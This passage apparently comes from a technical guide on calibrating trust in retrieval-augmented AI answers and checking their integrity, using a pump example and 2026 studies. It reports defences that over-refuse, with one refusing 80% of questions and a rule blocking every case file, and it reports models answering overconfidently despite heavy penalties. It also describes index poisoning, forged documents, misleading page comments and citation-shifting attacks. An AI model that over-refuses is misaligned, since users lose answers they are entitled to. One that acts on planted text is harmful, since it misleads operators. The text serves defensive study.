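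The probability rule gives only a lower bound, so the calculation may still be sound if more than 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. If fewer than 80% are right, that is a warning. Min–max values aren't probabilities, so the operator should look up how often answers with a given min–max value turned out right and use that frequency instead. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 74.5% of answers are right overall, a system that scored every answer 0.745 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

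Now suppose an attacker plants forgeries that the system trusts as much as genuine documents, and 50 false answers reach a score of 0.8. The group with that score then has 100 answers, of which 41 are right, although neither the formula nor the honest documents have changed. Calibration measures how often answers with a given score are right for a particular mix of questions and documents, and the attacker changes that mix by adding false answers with high scores.

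Models' own confidence ratings have a similar problem. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) put 150 questions about UK building rules to a RAG system, which rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Of the answers with the top rating, 91.4% were right on the genuine documents and 61.6% were right after the index was poisoned. On the poisoned index, the ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

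Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested four models that choose an action without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 arithmetic tasks came in three versions, which differed only in an outsider's comment on the page. The average calibration error was 2.6% with a harmless comment, 36.7% when the comment stated a false result, and 36.1% when it misstated what a number or symbol meant. Raising the confidence cut-off for accepting answers would not have helped much. The false result led one model, Jev 1.13, to give wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 46% of the tasks it had answered correctly without it.

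### Whether outsiders can change a protected answer

An answer has integrity only if no change to the untrusted sources can alter it. A single change that alters the answer is enough to fail this test, so accuracy rates can't establish whether an answer has integrity.

In the browser tests by Li and colleagues, letting a model write about 28 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on misleading pages from 37 out of 96 to 92 out of 96. With that reasoning, we can trust its answers much more. But the model had answered every task correctly without the misleading comments, so an outsider's comment still changed the answer on four pages.

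In the pump example, the protected output is the answer drawn from the register and the manual. The operator keeps those two documents fixed and, in turn, removes the forum post, replaces it with the opposite claim, with instructions to the model and with a very long text, and adds a hundred copies of it. The answer, its label and the decision whether to answer should stay the same each time. The operator has to make these changes in the index, before retrieval, because a large number of posts might push the manual out of the results.

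Integrity has to be proved from the system's design, in which the step that produces the protected answer never receives untrusted text. No number of such trials can prove it, because the condition covers every text an outsider might write. The trials check whether the system follows the design.

The thesis by He shows why this is necessary. One of its defences removed every retrieved passage from documents that were not on an approved list. But the system built a graph of facts from all its documents, and the descriptions in that graph carried no provenance. Records of everything the model read in six runs, on two questions where the attack still worked, showed the false claim in the graph's descriptions every time and never in the passages. Inspecting the passages' labels would have found nothing wrong, but changing the planted text and checking whether the answer changed could have exposed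 the leak.

### Cited documents and influential documents

An auditor may want to check an answer's citations against the documents that affected it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a system that separately measures whether the answer is right, whether it cites the documents that contain the supporting facts, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

Faizan and Alharthi used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions each require facts from more than one document. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, received ten documents per question and could cite two. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% on average against the known supporting documents. This run did not measure the documents' influence on the answers, because Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test, which would have required about eleven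 times as much computation.

Their evidence for a gap between citation and influence is one worked example, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the right two documents. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each of the ten documents in turn:

| | Influential | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

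The measure of influence makes these numbers hard to interpret. Changes in the answer's wording make up 80% of the score and changes in its citations make up 20%, so rewording a "yes" counts as influence. A document counts as influential if it scores at least the median for that question, so about half the documents or more qualify unless a minimum score excludes some. The average score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been about 0.65 or higher. By this measure, removing even a "weak" document changed most of the answer.

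Shuffling the ten documents would give a useful baseline. If it changes the wording as much as removing one document does, the score gives little information about the removed document.

Changes in the probability of a specific answer are better evidence. *CiteShade* (2026) studies attacks in which a planted document causes a wrong answer that cites a different source. It reports that removing sources one at a time identified the planted document as the most influential in every successful attack of three types, with 20 cases of each. Each of those answers depended on a single document, which is the easiest case for this method.

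Training models to answer correctly doesn't seem to reduce the rate of citations attached after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three trained search agents with the models they started from, on four datasets each. The rate showed no clear change in eleven of the twelve comparisons and rose by 3 percentage points in the other. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

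### What benchmarks leave out

An operator who wants to use an existing test will find only partial ones. The survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues lists 25 benchmark entries, and none covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects on other systems and the repair of any damage. Retrieval benchmarks label the evidence but include no tools or memory, while security benchmarks include attacks and tool calls but don't label the evidence for each claim.

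Wang and colleagues selected and rated the benchmarks themselves, starting from fifteen known publications, so they may have missed some. They argue that benchmarks need labelled links between steps and a score for repairs, rather than more tasks of the current kind.

Three newer benchmarks cover additional parts of the chain, but none seems to cover all of it. LaunderBench labels whether sources share an origin, but tests only the step from retrieved pages to answer. *LMLineage* (2026) labels 71 sentences from a Chinese-language web agent's answers by whether each came from the input or from the model itself. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether agents that work with data can trace a problem to its cause and support the finding with evidence.

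For now, an operator can write a small test by inventing a pump, a register, a manual and a few posts, so that the correct provenance record is known in advance. Using invented facts also prevents the model from answering from its training data. To check the links between steps, the operator can remove each input in turn and replay the run, which takes one replay per link.

### Setting the threshold

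How high a trust value must be depends on what someone will do with the answer. Let $p$ be the credence, $C_w$ the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$, and refusing has an expected cost of $pC_r$. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

$$p \ge \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_r}.$$

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. With invented costs, it gives very different thresholds for the same pump:

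| Action | Wrong acceptance | Wrong refusal | Threshold | Pump answer at 0.804 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which manual page to read first | \$10 | \$20 | 0.33 | Accept |
| Test the pump behind a relief valve | \$400 | \$100 | 0.80 | Accept, barely |
| Run it unattended near staff | \$100,000 | \$100 | 0.999 | Refuse |

Lowering the manual's value from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces the probability to 0.798 and reverses the middle decision. If the sources don't fail independently, the probability could be as low as 0.7. A person should review any decision that such a small change in a value would reverse.

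Software should apply the threshold, because models apply it badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, most of them now dated, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 times as many points as a right one earned. At that penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Applying the threshold to their stated confidence improved the average score of all ten on a set of very hard questions. The scores were still below zero, which is what a model would score by never answering, because the models were overconfident.

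Any report of how well a defence works must also include refusals. With the approved list in He's thesis, the system answered 85.7% of poisoned questions correctly and 14.3% wrongly. Adding two further checks reduced wrong answers to about 3%, but the system then refused 80% of the questions. If every refusal does equal harm, the extra checks are worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a refusal. That comparison leaves out questions that were not poisoned, on which the strictest configurations lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy. A completeness rule that Salas tested on a new set of thirty simulated case files blocked all of them, both complete and incomplete.

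The formula assumes that $p$ is a calibrated probability, and an attacker who knows the threshold will try to push a false answer above it. For actions that are hard to undo, the operator should therefore require that the answer come from trusted sources alone and that its credence reach the threshold. Without the forum post, the pump answer comes from trusted sources alone, but its credence is 0.72, far short of the 0.999 threshold, so someone should call the manufacturer before leaving the pump to run unattended.
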